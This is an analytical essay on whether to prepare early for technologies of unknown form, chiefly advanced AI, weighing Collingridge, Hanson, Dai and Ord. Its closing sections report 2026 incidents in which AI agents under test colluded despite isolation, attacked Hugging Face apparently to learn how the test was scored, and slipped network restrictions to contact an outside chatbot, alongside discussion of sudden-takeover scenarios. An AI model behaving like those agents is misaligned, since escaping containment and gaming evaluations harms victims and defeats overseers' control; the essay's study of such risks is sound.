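# Whether to prepare for unprecedented technologies whose form cannot yet be known

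## The question and its parts

Preparing for an unprecedented technology means doing research, planning or rule-making now for something that does not exist yet and that nobody can describe in detail. People who favour it worry that some technologies could do great harm soon after they arrive, before anyone could work out a response. Their critics mostly point to other uses for the effort. A foundation that can fund one researcher for a year, for example, could support work on a technology of unknown design or on a known problem, or it could keep the money until the technology's form is clearer. Most of the debate has been about advanced artificial intelligence, where the economist Robin Hanson has argued that most such work can wait. Offshore engineers, cryptographers and vaccine researchers have faced versions of the same choice.

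Speculative advance work is work on a technology that does not yet exist and whose design is unknown, such as a school drafting rules for whatever device will replace the smartphone. Targeted work is work on a problem that people can already observe and describe, such as the same school drafting rules for the phones its pupils have now. Teachers can count those phones, watch how pupils use them and find out within a term whether a rule helps, but they can't do any of this for the successor device.

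It also matters which facts about the future technology are missing. Its form is how engineers build it, and its function is what it can do. Candles, gas lamps and electric bulbs differ in form but share a function, light after dark. Someone in 1750 who knew only that cheap, bright light was coming could have thought usefully about night shifts in workshops, because these follow from the function. But they could not have prepared for faulty wiring, because that hazard is specific to electric lighting.

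### What "unprecedented" adds

People often prepare for events that have not happened yet but are familiar in kind. A town that has never flooded, for example, can use the flood records of towns upriver. An unprecedented technology has no record of failures to study and no prototype on which to test remedies, and experts do not agree on a list of candidate designs. The lack of a list is probably the worst of these gaps, because even a long list would let people prepare for the most likely designs.

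Engineers rate a technology's maturity by "technology readiness levels", a scale that NASA devised. The European Commission's version runs from basic research at level 1 to a product on the market at level 9. De Jong (2025), in *Ethics Readiness of Technology*, placed quantum computers in the lowest three levels because nobody had a prototype that could scale up. At those levels, she argues, detailed questions about a technology's consequences are premature, and ethicists do better to examine the promises and assumptions attached to it. Once working devices appear, studying the consequences becomes possible and necessary.

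The philosopher Seth Lazar draws the line elsewhere in *Anticipatory AI Ethics* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. His "technological horizon" encloses the possible worlds that people can understand reasonably well from present systems and institutions. Beyond the horizon, he says, people can influence the technology only by stopping the research altogether. Lazar suspects that even radically transformative AI lies inside the horizon, because he expects its architecture to resemble that of today's systems. Someone who expects a very different architecture will place it outside. So two people can agree about how much is at stake and still disagree about whether the technology is unprecedented in the sense that matters.

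The question involves three separate unknowns: whether the technology will come, when, and in what form. Doubt about whether and when is ordinary. A householder doesn't know whether or when the kitchen will catch fire, but buys an extinguisher anyway because it will work whenever a fire starts. Such doubt lowers the value of preparing but doesn't change what the preparation should be. Doubt about form is the hard part of the problem because it does change what the preparation should be. The householder would then have to choose an extinguisher without knowing what will burn, and water makes an oil fire worse.

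Such uncertainty does not always prevent preparation, though. Meckel, Hacker and colleagues (2025), in *The Goldilocks zone of governing technology*, divide the uncertainty about quantum computing into its physics, its technical development (the timeline, the extent and the uses) and its effects on society. The uncertainty is considerable in all three. Yet since 1994, when the mathematician Peter Shor published a method for factoring large numbers on a quantum computer, cryptographers have known that a large enough machine could break much of the encryption now in use. Meckel and colleagues cite estimates that breaking the strongest systems would take several million qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer) or more, far beyond present hardware. People can start replacing the encryption without knowing what those qubits will be made of. De Jong treats this as an exception to her rule.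 She accepts that the harm could be severe enough to justify early attention to consequences, provided that the expectations behind it are realistic and well supported.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, gave the standard statement of the timing problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) sets out his argument. To avoid harm from a technology, someone must know that it has or will have harmful effects while it is still possible to change it. Early on, change is possible but the knowledge is missing. In Collingridge's words, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?*, 2012). By the time the harmful effects are known, change has become slow and expensive.

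His example was the car. In 1908 a government could easily have altered the design and use of cars, but nobody could have predicted air pollution or the harm from lead in petrol. By the time Collingridge wrote, everyone could see the damage, and cities had grown up around cars. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a technology's effects become evident only when people build it, deploy it, scale it up and work it into economic and social life. Change gets harder because other technologies come to depend on the first one, so altering it means altering them too. Collingridge called this entrenchment.

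In 1908, people could examine existing cars. Speculative preparation begins before the technology exists, so it faces a harder version of the first half of Collingridge's dilemma, that a technology's effects are difficult to predict early on. The second half, that a technology is difficult to control once established, may matter less because much preparation doesn't involve controlling the technology. New encryption, for example, changes what a quantum computer can break without changing the computer. People who cite Collingridge for or against early preparation often overlook this difference.

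Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, found that the literature on responsible innovation cites Collingridge's dilemma widely but usually engages little with the rest of his argument. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026), which proposes a way to score how well countries have prepared for the possibility of sentient AI, is a recent example. It uses the dilemma to argue that governments should build institutions now, while AI architectures are still changing, rather than wait for proof of consciousness. This argument uses the half of the dilemma about control becoming harder and more expensive over time, but gives little attention to the other half, which is that nobody yet knows what the institutions should do. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, include both halves in what they call the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers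 who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

*The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) describes two possible responses, which are to keep regulation flexible enough to follow events or to try to predict possible futures early. Collingridge favoured flexibility. He wanted decisions to be "corrigible", meaning that people can discover a mistake quickly and undo it cheaply. De Jong objects that designing something to be flexible already takes some foresight about what might go wrong, which brings back the original problem of ignorance. She also argues that some dangers come from a technology's purpose, so adjusting the technology cannot remove them, and gives code-breaking by quantum computers as an example.

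*The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) criticizes the dilemma for identifying a timing problem without explaining what causes it. For a funder, the more pressing gap is that the dilemma doesn't show whether acting early or acting late has the greater drawbacks, which a person with one year to allocate needs to know.

### A test for early work

The comparison uses five quantities. The arrival probability, p, is the chance that the technology arrives in the period under consideration. The fit, f, is the chance, given arrival, that the early work applies to the form the technology takes. The benefit of readiness, B, is the loss people avoid if a fitting preparation is complete when the technology arrives. The benefit of late effort, L, is the loss they avoid if they start work only once the technology has taken shape. The total cost of the early work is c.

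Early work pays off only if the technology comes and the work fits it. Even then, all it earns is the margin over what a late start would have achieved. So early work beats waiting when

p × f × (B − L) > c

or, in words, when the chance of arrival, times the chance of fit, times the extra loss that readiness prevents, exceeds the cost.

The more familiar of the two probabilities is p, which forecasters at least try to estimate. It has to be stated for a given period, since a technology that is unlikely within ten years may be likely within fifty. The uncertainty about the technology's form is all contained in f, which depends on the work as well as on the technology. For the same future machine, f can be high for a study of what the machine will do and close to zero for a study of how to repair it.

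Enthusiasts for preparation tend to skip subtracting L. Early work on an enormous possible harm can still be worth little if a late start would prevent nearly all of the damage. L is low when the technology spreads quickly once it takes shape, or when the remedy's steps must be done in sequence, so that adding people cannot speed it up. When the technology spreads slowly and the remedy is quick, L is close to B and there is hardly any reason to start early.

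Lazar gives four conditions that favour anticipatory work, which correspond fairly well to these factors. Rapid progress raises p. A short gap between discovery and widespread use lowers L. A wide spread between the best and worst outcomes raises B, and having ways to influence the outcome is roughly what keeps f above zero. He grants that the short gap is contentious for AI, because research often takes time to become products. He answers that much of the economy already runs on software from the companies that do or finance the research, so a new model can reach billions of people through an update. If he is wrong about the gap, L is higher than he thinks, and the case for early work weakens even if he is right about everything else.

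Collingridge would have rejected the whole exercise. He followed the philosopher Karl Popper in holding that no decision can ever be justified, and he thought that people make choices about new technologies under ignorance, with no probabilities to multiply. De Jong reports a similar worry about applying the usual definition of risk, probability times impact, to cases where the probabilities are "sheer unknowns".

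Croy replies that prediction comes in degrees. In 1990 nobody could foresee all the consequences of the electric car, but people could forecast them far better than anyone in 1908 could have forecast those of the petrol car. He adds that Collingridge's objection also undermines Collingridge's own advice to buy flexibility, because nobody can use that advice without estimating how much flexibility costs and how bad the mistakes will be. This seems right, since a funder who picks the targeted project over the speculative one has taken some view of p and f, written down or not. But the estimates can still be poor. With no prototype to examine, estimating f in particular is more like forecasting the effects of the petrol car in 1908 than those of the electric car in 1990. The test is more useful for finding which factor two people disagree about than for producing a verdict.

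### What early work costs

Money is the easy part of c. A grant has a figure on it.

The harder part is talent, which has to be drawn away from known problems. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann criticised ethicists of nanotechnology for this in 2007. By de Jong's account, he argued that they began with "if" and ended up treating a hypothetical device as a present moral problem, which drew thought away from pressing matters. She sees something similar in her own field, where quantum sensors are close to practical use but the ethical literature, as she reads it, tends to focus on quantum computing and communication because the scenarios are more dramatic. Lazar dismisses the complaint that attention to future risks distracts from current harms. He says that whether advocacy for one cause takes from another or adds to it is an empirical matter, and that future risks may turn out to be the more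 serious ones. This is a fair answer about public attention, which can grow, but a weaker one about researchers' time, since a year working on one problem is a year unavailable for others.

Bengio and colleagues warn that committing too early can entrench ineffective measures. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) identifies examples of over-extension in early attempts to regulate cyber activities. Genus and Stirling recount Collingridge's "hedging circle", in which such a commitment can seem justified by its own effects. Energy planners assume generous growth in demand, just in case, and build power stations to meet it. Consumers adjust to the plentiful supply, demand rises, and the forecast looks sound, while smaller-scale supply and energy efficiency never get a proper trial. Collingridge advised favoring options with low fixed costs when the cost of correcting a mistake is unknown.

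The history of the internet is usually cited as a reason to act early, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) does. Early design decisions built in security weaknesses that troubled governments for decades. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released an internet worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, and then could not stop it. But the same history is also a reason for caution about acting early, because if early choices last, so will a mistaken safeguard chosen before anyone understood the technology.

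People who warn about a technology and turn out to be wrong can also lose credibility, and can expect more skepticism next time, even if they are then right. Lazar lists predictions about digital technology that fared badly: that recommendation algorithms would inevitably trap people in filter bubbles, that targeted advertising would turn them into puppets, and that text from language models would destroy democratic institutions by itself. However, it is not always clear whether a warning was wrong. Discrimination by machine-learning systems has so far done less damage than the early literature might have led readers to fear. Lazar attributes this to researchers who exposed the problem in time, proposed remedies and argued against deploying the worst systems. He may well be right, but he gives no measure of how much harm they prevented. Without one, outsiders cannot tell whether the researchers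 averted a danger or raised a false alarm, so even preparation that worked can damage the credibility of the people who did it.

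## The case for waiting, and what waiting loses

Hanson agrees that advanced AI will eventually deserve a lot of attention. He disagrees with people who work on its risks mostly about timing. In *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, an interview recorded in September 2019 by AI Impacts, a research group on the future of AI, he said that people should usually wait until a technology has appeared in substantial form before they try to foresee its problems. He allowed that there can be exceptions, but said that someone has to argue for them.

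Hanson had set out much of the case in August 2017 on his blog, Overcoming Bias. Firms, cities and nations are far more powerful than most individuals, and in his view smarter, yet law, competition, social norms and politics mostly keep them under control. He saw no clear reason why these mechanisms would stop working once organisations ran on AI. He admitted that they sometimes fail, but thought people knew too little about the design and motives of future AI systems to gain much from working on the failures decades or centuries ahead.

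### What a late start gains

People who start preparing later know more. Hanson asked his interviewers to imagine giving people in the year 1000 the job of dealing with nuclear war, social media addiction or invasions of privacy by the police. He said it would have been crazy to build a field of experts on nuclear conflict then, because a field is only useful shortly before someone needs it.

In 2023 Hanson made the same point about people in 1500 trying to control twentieth-century weapons and organisations. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a reply from that year, grants that control is hard in both cases but finds the comparison otherwise misleading, because advanced AI would probably be far more intelligent than the people controlling it, failure would probably mean extinction, and all of this could happen within a decade or two. The short timeline weakens the analogy most. People in the year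 1000 were 945 years early for the atomic bomb, while physicists in 1939, just after the discovery of fission, were six years early, and nobody can tell from the example which group they resemble. Hanson more or less concedes this. He says the time it takes to build a field should roughly match the time until someone needs it, and the mistake is to be off by a factor of ten or a thousand.

Saved money also grows. At 5% a year, $100,000 becomes about $265,000 after 20 years. Suppose that a researcher costs $100,000 a year at both dates, and that work done today has a 30% chance of fitting the technology that eventually arrives. Spending the money now buys an expected 0.3 years of research that fits. Saving it buys 2.65 years, nearly all of which should fit if the design is visible by then. For spending now to break even, a year of early research that fits would have to be worth about nine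 years of later research. If researchers' pay rises by 2% a year, the saved money buys only about 1.8 years, and the early year would have to be worth about six later ones. The saver also still has the money if the technology never arrives.

Hanson also thinks that useful safety work usually needs a concrete design. Engineers who build a nuclear plant work out what would happen if a particular pipe burst or strut broke, then consider pairs of failures, and change the design to remove the worst outcomes. They can do this because they have a plan that specifies the parts. Hanson says that people almost never do it well from a sparse, abstract description. In terms of the test for early work, he believes that f is very low for nearly all detailed safety research until the technology takes shape.

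Hanson's last reason for waiting is that false alarms use up credibility. He compares people who warn about AI with the enthusiasts who have said for fifty years that now is the time to colonise space. An engineer who says that a pipe will break soon loses credibility if it holds, but one who says only that it could break does not. Hanson would prefer a hundred careful experts without a hundred thousand fans, and he cites computer security as a field that works this way. The example is awkward for him because he adds that most firms listen politely to security experts and then ignore them. Quiet experts may therefore keep their credibility but still fail to get anyone to act.

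Some early work is still justified despite these arguments. Hanson says that even when it is too soon to work on a problem, some people should be asking whether the time has come, and they need to work on the problem a little to judge this competently. For AI, he thought a dozen people could be enough, or perhaps a hundred if their research was also interesting for other reasons. He suggested they might set up a tracking system to tell everyone else when to start.

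### Why the argument needs gradual progress

A tracking system only helps if there is something to track. Hanson therefore emphasizes what he calls lumpiness, the degree to which progress comes in a few large jumps rather than many small steps. Car crashes are small and local, so people could wait for them to happen and learn from them. If AI improves gradually, weak systems will go wrong in small ways before strong systems can go wrong in large ones.

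Lumpiness also changes the odds of an early surprise. If a technology with an average wait of two centuries depends on a single discovery that could come at any time, the chance is 1 in 200 every year, or almost 10% over the next twenty years. If it instead depends on a hundred steps in sequence, each of which takes two years on average but may take much more or less, the average wait is still two centuries. But the fast and slow steps mostly cancel out, so the total will typically be within about twenty years of the average, and arrival in the next twenty years is practically impossible. Two people can therefore agree about the average date and still have very different values of p for any period that a funder cares about.

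Hanson's evidence for small steps comes mostly from outside AI. The most cited papers account for a relatively small part of all citations, and the pattern looks much the same in every field, including mathematics. He reasons that if a few big ideas drove research, a few papers would collect most of the citations. He also recalls a record of the best locomotive at each date since about 1800, in which the biggest jumps make up a small fraction of the overall improvement. Big insights do occur, he says, but they usually need many small matching insights before they work, which spreads out their effect.

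In June 2022 he restated the argument in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* on Overcoming Bias and answered the objection that particular technologies often leap forward. He wrote that narrow technologies may do so, but that their leaps add up to smoother change across a category as wide as energy or transport, and that "mental tasks" is wider than either. Even AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, fits his account fairly well. It looked ahead of the trend by date, but he recalled an analysis that found it was on trend for the computing power it used.

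The citation evidence is weak because citations measure how researchers divide credit, which may have little to do with how much a discovery improves a machine. Locomotive speed and efficiency are better evidence because they measure the machine's performance directly. But even a smooth improvement in the parts can have an abrupt effect if it crosses a threshold. Hanson's own account of human origins is an example. He accepts the view that human brains differ from chimpanzee brains by modest improvements, such as better imitation and finer control of movement. Together these crossed a threshold that let people accumulate culture, and humans then advanced rapidly. Someone tracking only brain anatomy would have had little warning of this.

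### The sudden local jump

Hanson says his conclusion would reverse in a scenario called "foom", which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who once shared the blog with him, had argued for. In this scenario, a small team finds a large improvement in the design of its AI system. The improved system helps the team quickly find more improvements, while everyone else advances much less. Within hours to months, the system is better than the rest of the world combined at some decisive task, such as taking resources or improving itself.

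This scenario requires the jump to be local, meaning that one initially small project outruns everybody else, including similar projects. Machines could become much smarter than people, even soon, and a world full of smart machines could grow very fast, without this happening. If it did happen, law and competition could not restrain the winner, and safety would depend on whether the system had a safe design when it started. Late effort would achieve almost nothing, so L would be close to zero. Since nobody could say when the jump would come, preparation would have to happen now.

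Hanson accepts this reasoning but rejects its premise. He thinks foom is much less likely than Yudkowsky does, and infers that working on AI risk now has much lower social value.

Even a low probability of no warning can matter a great deal, though. A commenter on a reply to Hanson pointed out that today's money should go to the scenario without warning, because a warning would bring in much more money later. Suppose that the chance of no warning is 10%, and that a late start would prevent 90% of the avoidable loss, B, if a warning came and none of it otherwise. On average, readiness then prevents 0.1 × B + 0.9 × 0.1 × B = 0.19B more loss than a late start does. Over half of this comes from the unlikely scenario. The calculation assumes that early work fits both scenarios equally well. It probably doesn't, because few people will have been preparing for a design that takes the whole world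 by surprise.

### Reasons for urgency without a jump

Hanson wrote in 2022 that he was puzzled by experts who rejected Yudkowsky's scenario but still thought AI risk was urgent. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, had already offered four reasons in *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*, which he drafted in response to the 2017 post.

One argument is that property rights may not survive large differences in ability between humans and AI systems, whether one system gets ahead or thousands do. This is a good reason to expect more damage, but it doesn't show that anyone has to start early. Hanson had the same complaint about other arguments he heard in 2019, which explained why the consequences might be bad but not why the work couldn't wait.

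Dai's other reasons do concern timing. He expects that giving an AI system the right values, and stopping them from drifting, will make it more expensive to design and run. If the first human-level systems lack these safeguards, safer ones will have to compete against cheaper, established rivals. This is the entrenchment Collingridge described, caused here by market competition. Dai also expects AI systems to take over the economy gradually by their own standards but quickly by ours, which would leave people little time to solve the problem before they held only a small share of the economy. And he worries that superintelligent systems, which might follow soon after human-level ones, could use propaganda or clever philosophical arguments to change what people believe and want, so that people could lose the ability to respond at about the time they saw the need to.

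One commenter answered that control is part of the design process anyway, because an AI that nobody can control is useless. Taxi firms, for example, don't buy scheduling software that strands their passengers. However, the same commenter thought that full alignment of values was a different and probably much harder problem. A product can be controllable enough to sell without being safe enough to run a large part of the economy, and Dai thinks this second kind of safety will come too late.

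### Whether saved money can buy talent

In the discussion beneath Dai's post, Hanson argued that solving problems is mostly a matter of total resources, not time. Some problems take a certain amount of time however many resources they get, but AI safety did not look to him like one of them. If signs of trouble appeared, people could devote a lot of resources to it then, and they would have more to devote if they had saved.

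Several people doubted that research works like this. One compared the problem to inventing general relativity, arguing that fifty mediocre physicists could not have replaced Einstein and that even fifty Einsteins would not have finished fifty times as fast. Another guessed that a software project's output grows with time multiplied by the logarithm of the number of programmers, so going from ten programmers to a hundred only doubles it. But a third noted that adding teams helps a good deal when a problem needs just one breakthrough, which any small team might make. If each of ten teams has an independent 5% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 40%.

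Dai's own objection was that a researcher who stays away from AI safety this year does not cause two researchers to appear later. A funder can save, but Dai expected the field to have plenty of money once the warning signs were clear, so the savings would add to a large pool of money when qualified people were already hard to find. Hanson replied that if nobody can influence where money or talent goes, there is nothing to discuss. Dai agreed that both could be moved, for example to another good cause today, but denied that holding money back for AI safety would result in more AI safety work.

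Dai's point seems to me to weaken the compound interest calculation, though it does not refute it. The calculation assumes that a year of research can be bought in twenty years at a known price. If skilled people are the bottleneck, that price could rise much faster than 5% a year, and the saved money would then buy less research than spending it now. But the point mainly supports training people early, in skills they could use on whatever design arrives, and gives no support to early technical research on the wrong design.

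They also disagreed about how long the work would take. Dai thought that the safest approaches would require answers to hard philosophical problems, which might take a century even if people began at once, so a clear warning ten years ahead would come far too late. Hanson doubted that the philosophy would help much. He expected the useful work to begin when people could see the actual form of the systems and test concrete variations.

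### Ord's five timing effects

The philosopher Toby Ord, writing for the Global Priorities Project in 2014, asked when an hour of work against existential risk (roughly, the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent catastrophe) does the most good. He found one effect that favours late work and four that favour early work of particular kinds.

Nearsightedness is a reason to work on a threat later, because the further away it is, the harder it is to make out its form, its likelihood and the best way to tackle it. Ord imagines someone who spends a decade on the safety of self-improving AI. She may then learn that another risk was more serious, that policy mattered more than technical research, or that mainstream researchers would have done the same work anyway. Nobody could blame her for failing to foresee this, but she could have relied less on luck by waiting. Hanson makes the same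 point about knowledge, though Ord takes AI risk more seriously than he does.

Course setting is more valuable early, because a correction is worth more the sooner it comes. If a movement is training specialists in the wrong subject, finding out in the first year saves far more than finding out in the tenth. Hanson's small group asking whether it is time yet would be doing course setting.

Self-improvement also favours an early start. A student who plans to get a degree should get it early in a career, when more years remain to use it, and an organisation that fixes its management early benefits for longer. Ord counts only improvements that last and need little upkeep.

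Growth favours doing work early if it produces more resources later. Ord expected investments to return a few per cent a year after inflation, enough to buy twice as much labour after two or three decades. He thought recruiting could do far better, with one early hour perhaps producing a hundred later hours, until the people easiest to interest had all joined. He warned that very fast growth could change a movement's values or make it more likely to collapse. Hanson's advice to save and Ord's advice to recruit both rely on growth and leave direct research until later.

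Serial depth also favours early work. Some tasks have steps that must be done in order, as builders must finish one storey of a skyscraper before they start the next. If a safeguard needs ten steps, each taking a year and depending on the result of the one before, it will take ten years whether one team works on it or a hundred. If a clear warning comes four years before the harm, a funder who waited for it will have completed only four steps when the harm arrives. The $165,000 that the savings earned can't speed up the remaining six. To have the safeguard ready in time, someone would have had to finish the first six steps before the warning.

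Whether anyone could have done so depends on what the steps are. If the first six consist of general work, such as defining the problem and developing ways to measure it, people can take them without knowing the design. If the first step is to examine the design, an early start is impossible, however badly anyone needs one. Serial depth makes lateness more expensive but does nothing to raise f. (Whether AI systems could later take the steps much faster is a separate dispute.)

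Ord was less sure of this effect than of the others. The examples he knew from business spanned a couple of years at most, and he could not say how the gain compared with the loss from accidentally working on the wrong problem.

Combining these effects, he thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later, and that work on growth or direction could be worth ten times as much. He presents these figures as guesses. He accepted some early technical research for indirect reasons: to find out whether a risk was credible, to earn the subject academic respect, and to keep supporters who might lose interest if the work seemed too abstract.

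Ord's advice depended on how far away the risk was. In a survey of experts at the time, the median estimate for an even chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among the most prominent researchers, so Ord assumed that most of the risk was 25 to 35 years away. Growth and self-improvement both take time to produce results. With five years left, an hour of recruiting will not produce a hundred hours of expert work, and by Ord's reasoning people should be moving into direct research by then.

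### A century, checked against 2026

Hanson assumed much more time than Ord. In 2019 he put human-level AI at least a century away, and possibly several. Bergal (2019), one of his interviewers, thought this explained much of his disagreement with people who worry about AI risk. She is probably right, because over a hundred years money invested at 5% grows about 130-fold, and a ten-step task is not urgent.

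AI researchers tended to say forty or fifty years, but he did not believe them because their answers depended on the question. In one survey, researchers gave dates about twice as far off when asked when most people would lose their jobs as when asked when computers could do almost everything. He trusted them more on how far their own area had come in the past twenty years, because they could remember all the obstacles there that nobody had overcome.

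Measurements since then are hard to reconcile with an estimate of a century. METR, which evaluates AI systems, times tasks by how long they take a skilled person, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. "Time Horizon 1.1" (January 2026) put GPT-4, from March 2023, at 3.5 minutes and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 214 minutes. A correction in March 2026 lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%, which hardly affects the trend. In May METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and said it could not reliably measure anything longer with its tasks.

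Forecasts that the curve was about to flatten have not done well. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes how a Wharton team fitted several curves to METR's data in early 2026 and predicted a slowdown, but the next model landed well above the team's line. The essay acknowledges that every such curve must flatten eventually, but that doesn't mean it will flatten in the year someone analyses it.

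The rise has come through many successive models, which fits Hanson's view of lumpiness better than Yudkowsky's, but it has been very fast. Gradual progress doesn't guarantee a long warning, though Hanson tends to treat it as if it does. METR's January figure and later estimates give a doubling time of three to four months. At that rate, going from 16-hour tasks to 160-hour ones would take about ten to thirteen months. That would be too little time for a ten-step task, even though people would see the whole rise happen.

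The measurements have limits too, since METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Robert Wiblin of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours reviewed the year's evidence on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most mental work. He found the evidence impressive but less decisive than it first looks, partly because models still struggle with complex real-world tasks. The best tests of the gap between measured performance and real work are rather odd. They include simulated vending machines and a real café with an AI manager that has to deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork.

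People also disagree about whether AI is already speeding up AI research, which is how a sudden jump would begin. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises both sides. After examining Anthropic's internal data, METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration at the company. Outsiders cannot check this guess because the data aren't public. The technologist Ramez Naam answered that AI can still automate only short pieces of the research process, and that each gain in ability speeds up research by less than the one before. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas similarly concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

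Individual forecasts now differ by more than a century. According to Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano warned in late 2026 of a potential takeover by AI systems within six to twelve months. Dai once cited Christiano as someone who found the case for early work urgent without thinking foom very likely. Zvi puts the chance of AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 not far below 50%, and criticises people who treat that outcome as the baseline. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives AGI a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. These people follow the subject closely, but they are not a representative sample and are not all predicting the same event.

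Hanson has not moved nearly as far. In 2023 he expected an economic transition, most likely to an economy dominated by AI, sometime in the next few centuries. He thought it would last about a decade, which was plenty of time for ordinary testing to reveal problems. In an undated interview for Blaze Media's *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, from after the rise of large language models, he said AGI probably wouldn't arrive until 2150. He also recalled that AI demonstrations had misled him in 1983, which helps explain why he is slow to be impressed by new ones.

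Hanson could still be right about the date, but he has lost one of his main pieces of evidence from 2019. He said then that long-serving AI researchers were the most reliable source on how close the technology was, and that they almost all agreed it wasn't close. He added that he would be very surprised to meet one with broad experience who disagreed. In July 2026 chief scientists and co-founders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed a statement, reprinted in Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's newsletter, saying that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. Hanson could reply that people who profit from AI have an interest in saying so, as he said of researchers who ask for more funding. That may be true, but then he can no longer cite the same experts as evidence for a long wait.

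Others still defend something like Hanson's conditional position. AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote to a machine-learning conference, treats AI as something society can adapt to much as it has to other technologies, "unless and until" a discontinuity such as self-improving AI occurs. Like Hanson's position, this one is reassuring only to the extent that people are likely to notice the discontinuity in time.

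### The warnings of 2026

The events of summer 2026 partly tested that chance. Between 11 and 13 July, a swarm of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's August technical report, OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack during a test of their hacking abilities. METR's August investigation found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored.

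This supports Hanson in one important respect. A failure appeared in public while it was still limited, and it gave people a concrete system to study. By his rule, now is the right time to work on agents that break out of tests, because everyone can see the problem. In this report's terms, that work has become targeted.

But in July the victim announced the attack four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. In a 2023 post, Hanson had counted on owners to test and monitor their systems, and a commenter on *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* argued that firms track their revenue so closely that they would soon spot a misbehaving product. A critic replied that a dangerous system might not reduce revenue before it was too late, and that developers had no reliable way to measure dangerous abilities during training. The July attack was closer to the critic's description, and sales figures played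 no part in its discovery.

In August, Axios reported that OpenAI had paused part of its reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for two weeks. OpenAI wrote in "Path to Astra" (September 2026) that it also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 20 September, according to the Press Trust of India, an agent in training got past the network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then announced a much broader pause covering its most capable models. The Associated Press linked that pause instead to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. On either account, the safeguards in place when OpenAI resumed training in August did not prevent the need for another pause within a month.

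People outside the company disagreed about how much the pause meant. In *Is an AI Bubble Bursting?*, Shapira and the journalist Robert Wright debated whether it was just public relations. Shapira also says that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, no longer expects alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) to simply follow from progress. Governments took notice too. Shapira's *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright* lists a Federal Trade Commission investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic, and testimony to the US Senate by METR's Chris Painter on 30 September.

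So the signs came, and people responded within weeks, but it's much less clear that they had adequate tools to respond with. The signatories of the July statement asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for slowing automated AI research, when they already thought they might need them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September for the industry to slow down, and China rejected the call. An agreement between rival countries takes negotiation and then a way to check that each side is complying, and more money doesn't speed up either by much.

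A company can pause its own training in a day, but what it can accomplish during the pause depends on the remedy needed. If the remedy is a better filter on network traffic, two weeks may be enough, and Hanson's advice to wait for the concrete problem looks sensible. If the remedy requires years of research steps that must be done in order, a two-week pause allows very little of that work, and competitors keep working in the meantime. The incidents of 2026 don't show which kind of remedy is needed. The agents that caused them also left tens of thousands of messages for investigators to read, and a more capable system might leave fewer.

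## The option value of early thinking

Early work on a technology that nobody can yet describe can start with a small study, leaving the funder to decide later whether to pay for a complete remedy. For example, a foundation might give a chemist $20,000 to find out whether a coating will stick to wet steel. If it sticks, the foundation may spend another $500,000 on turning it into a product. If it doesn't, the foundation stops and has lost $20,000. The first payment bought an option, which is the ability to continue without any obligation to do so, and the study's option value is what that ability is worth.

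Sornette and Zajdenweber, in *Economic returns of research*, describe research in general this way. Their example is superconductivity, the flow of electricity without resistance, which occurs only in very cold materials. Even renowned scientists thought it very unlikely that anyone would beat the existing temperature record. Then J. G. Bednorz and K. A. Müller found a ceramic that superconducted at 33 degrees above absolute zero, and work on related materials eventually reached 135 degrees. But this is a single success chosen with hindsight. Without knowing how many other apparent dead ends led nowhere, a funder can't use it to decide how many to keep open.

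### Reasons to delay and reasons to inquire

People use "option value" for two arguments about timing that seem to conflict. One favors delaying an irreversible commitment while information is still coming in. Economists call the benefit of such a delay quasi-option value, an idea Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher introduced in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, applied similar reasoning to a planned ring road around Paris that threatened public forests.

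Suppose such a road is worth 55 if the planners build it now and 50 if they build it next year. The forest is worth either 20 or 80, with equal chances, and nobody will know which until next year. On average it is worth 50, so a planner who goes by the average builds at once and gets 55. A planner who waits will build a road worth 50 if the forest turns out to be worth 20, and keep the forest if it turns out to be worth 80, which averages 65. Henry proved that replacing uncertain values with their averages leads to too many irreversible decisions, even when the decision-maker doesn't mind risk.

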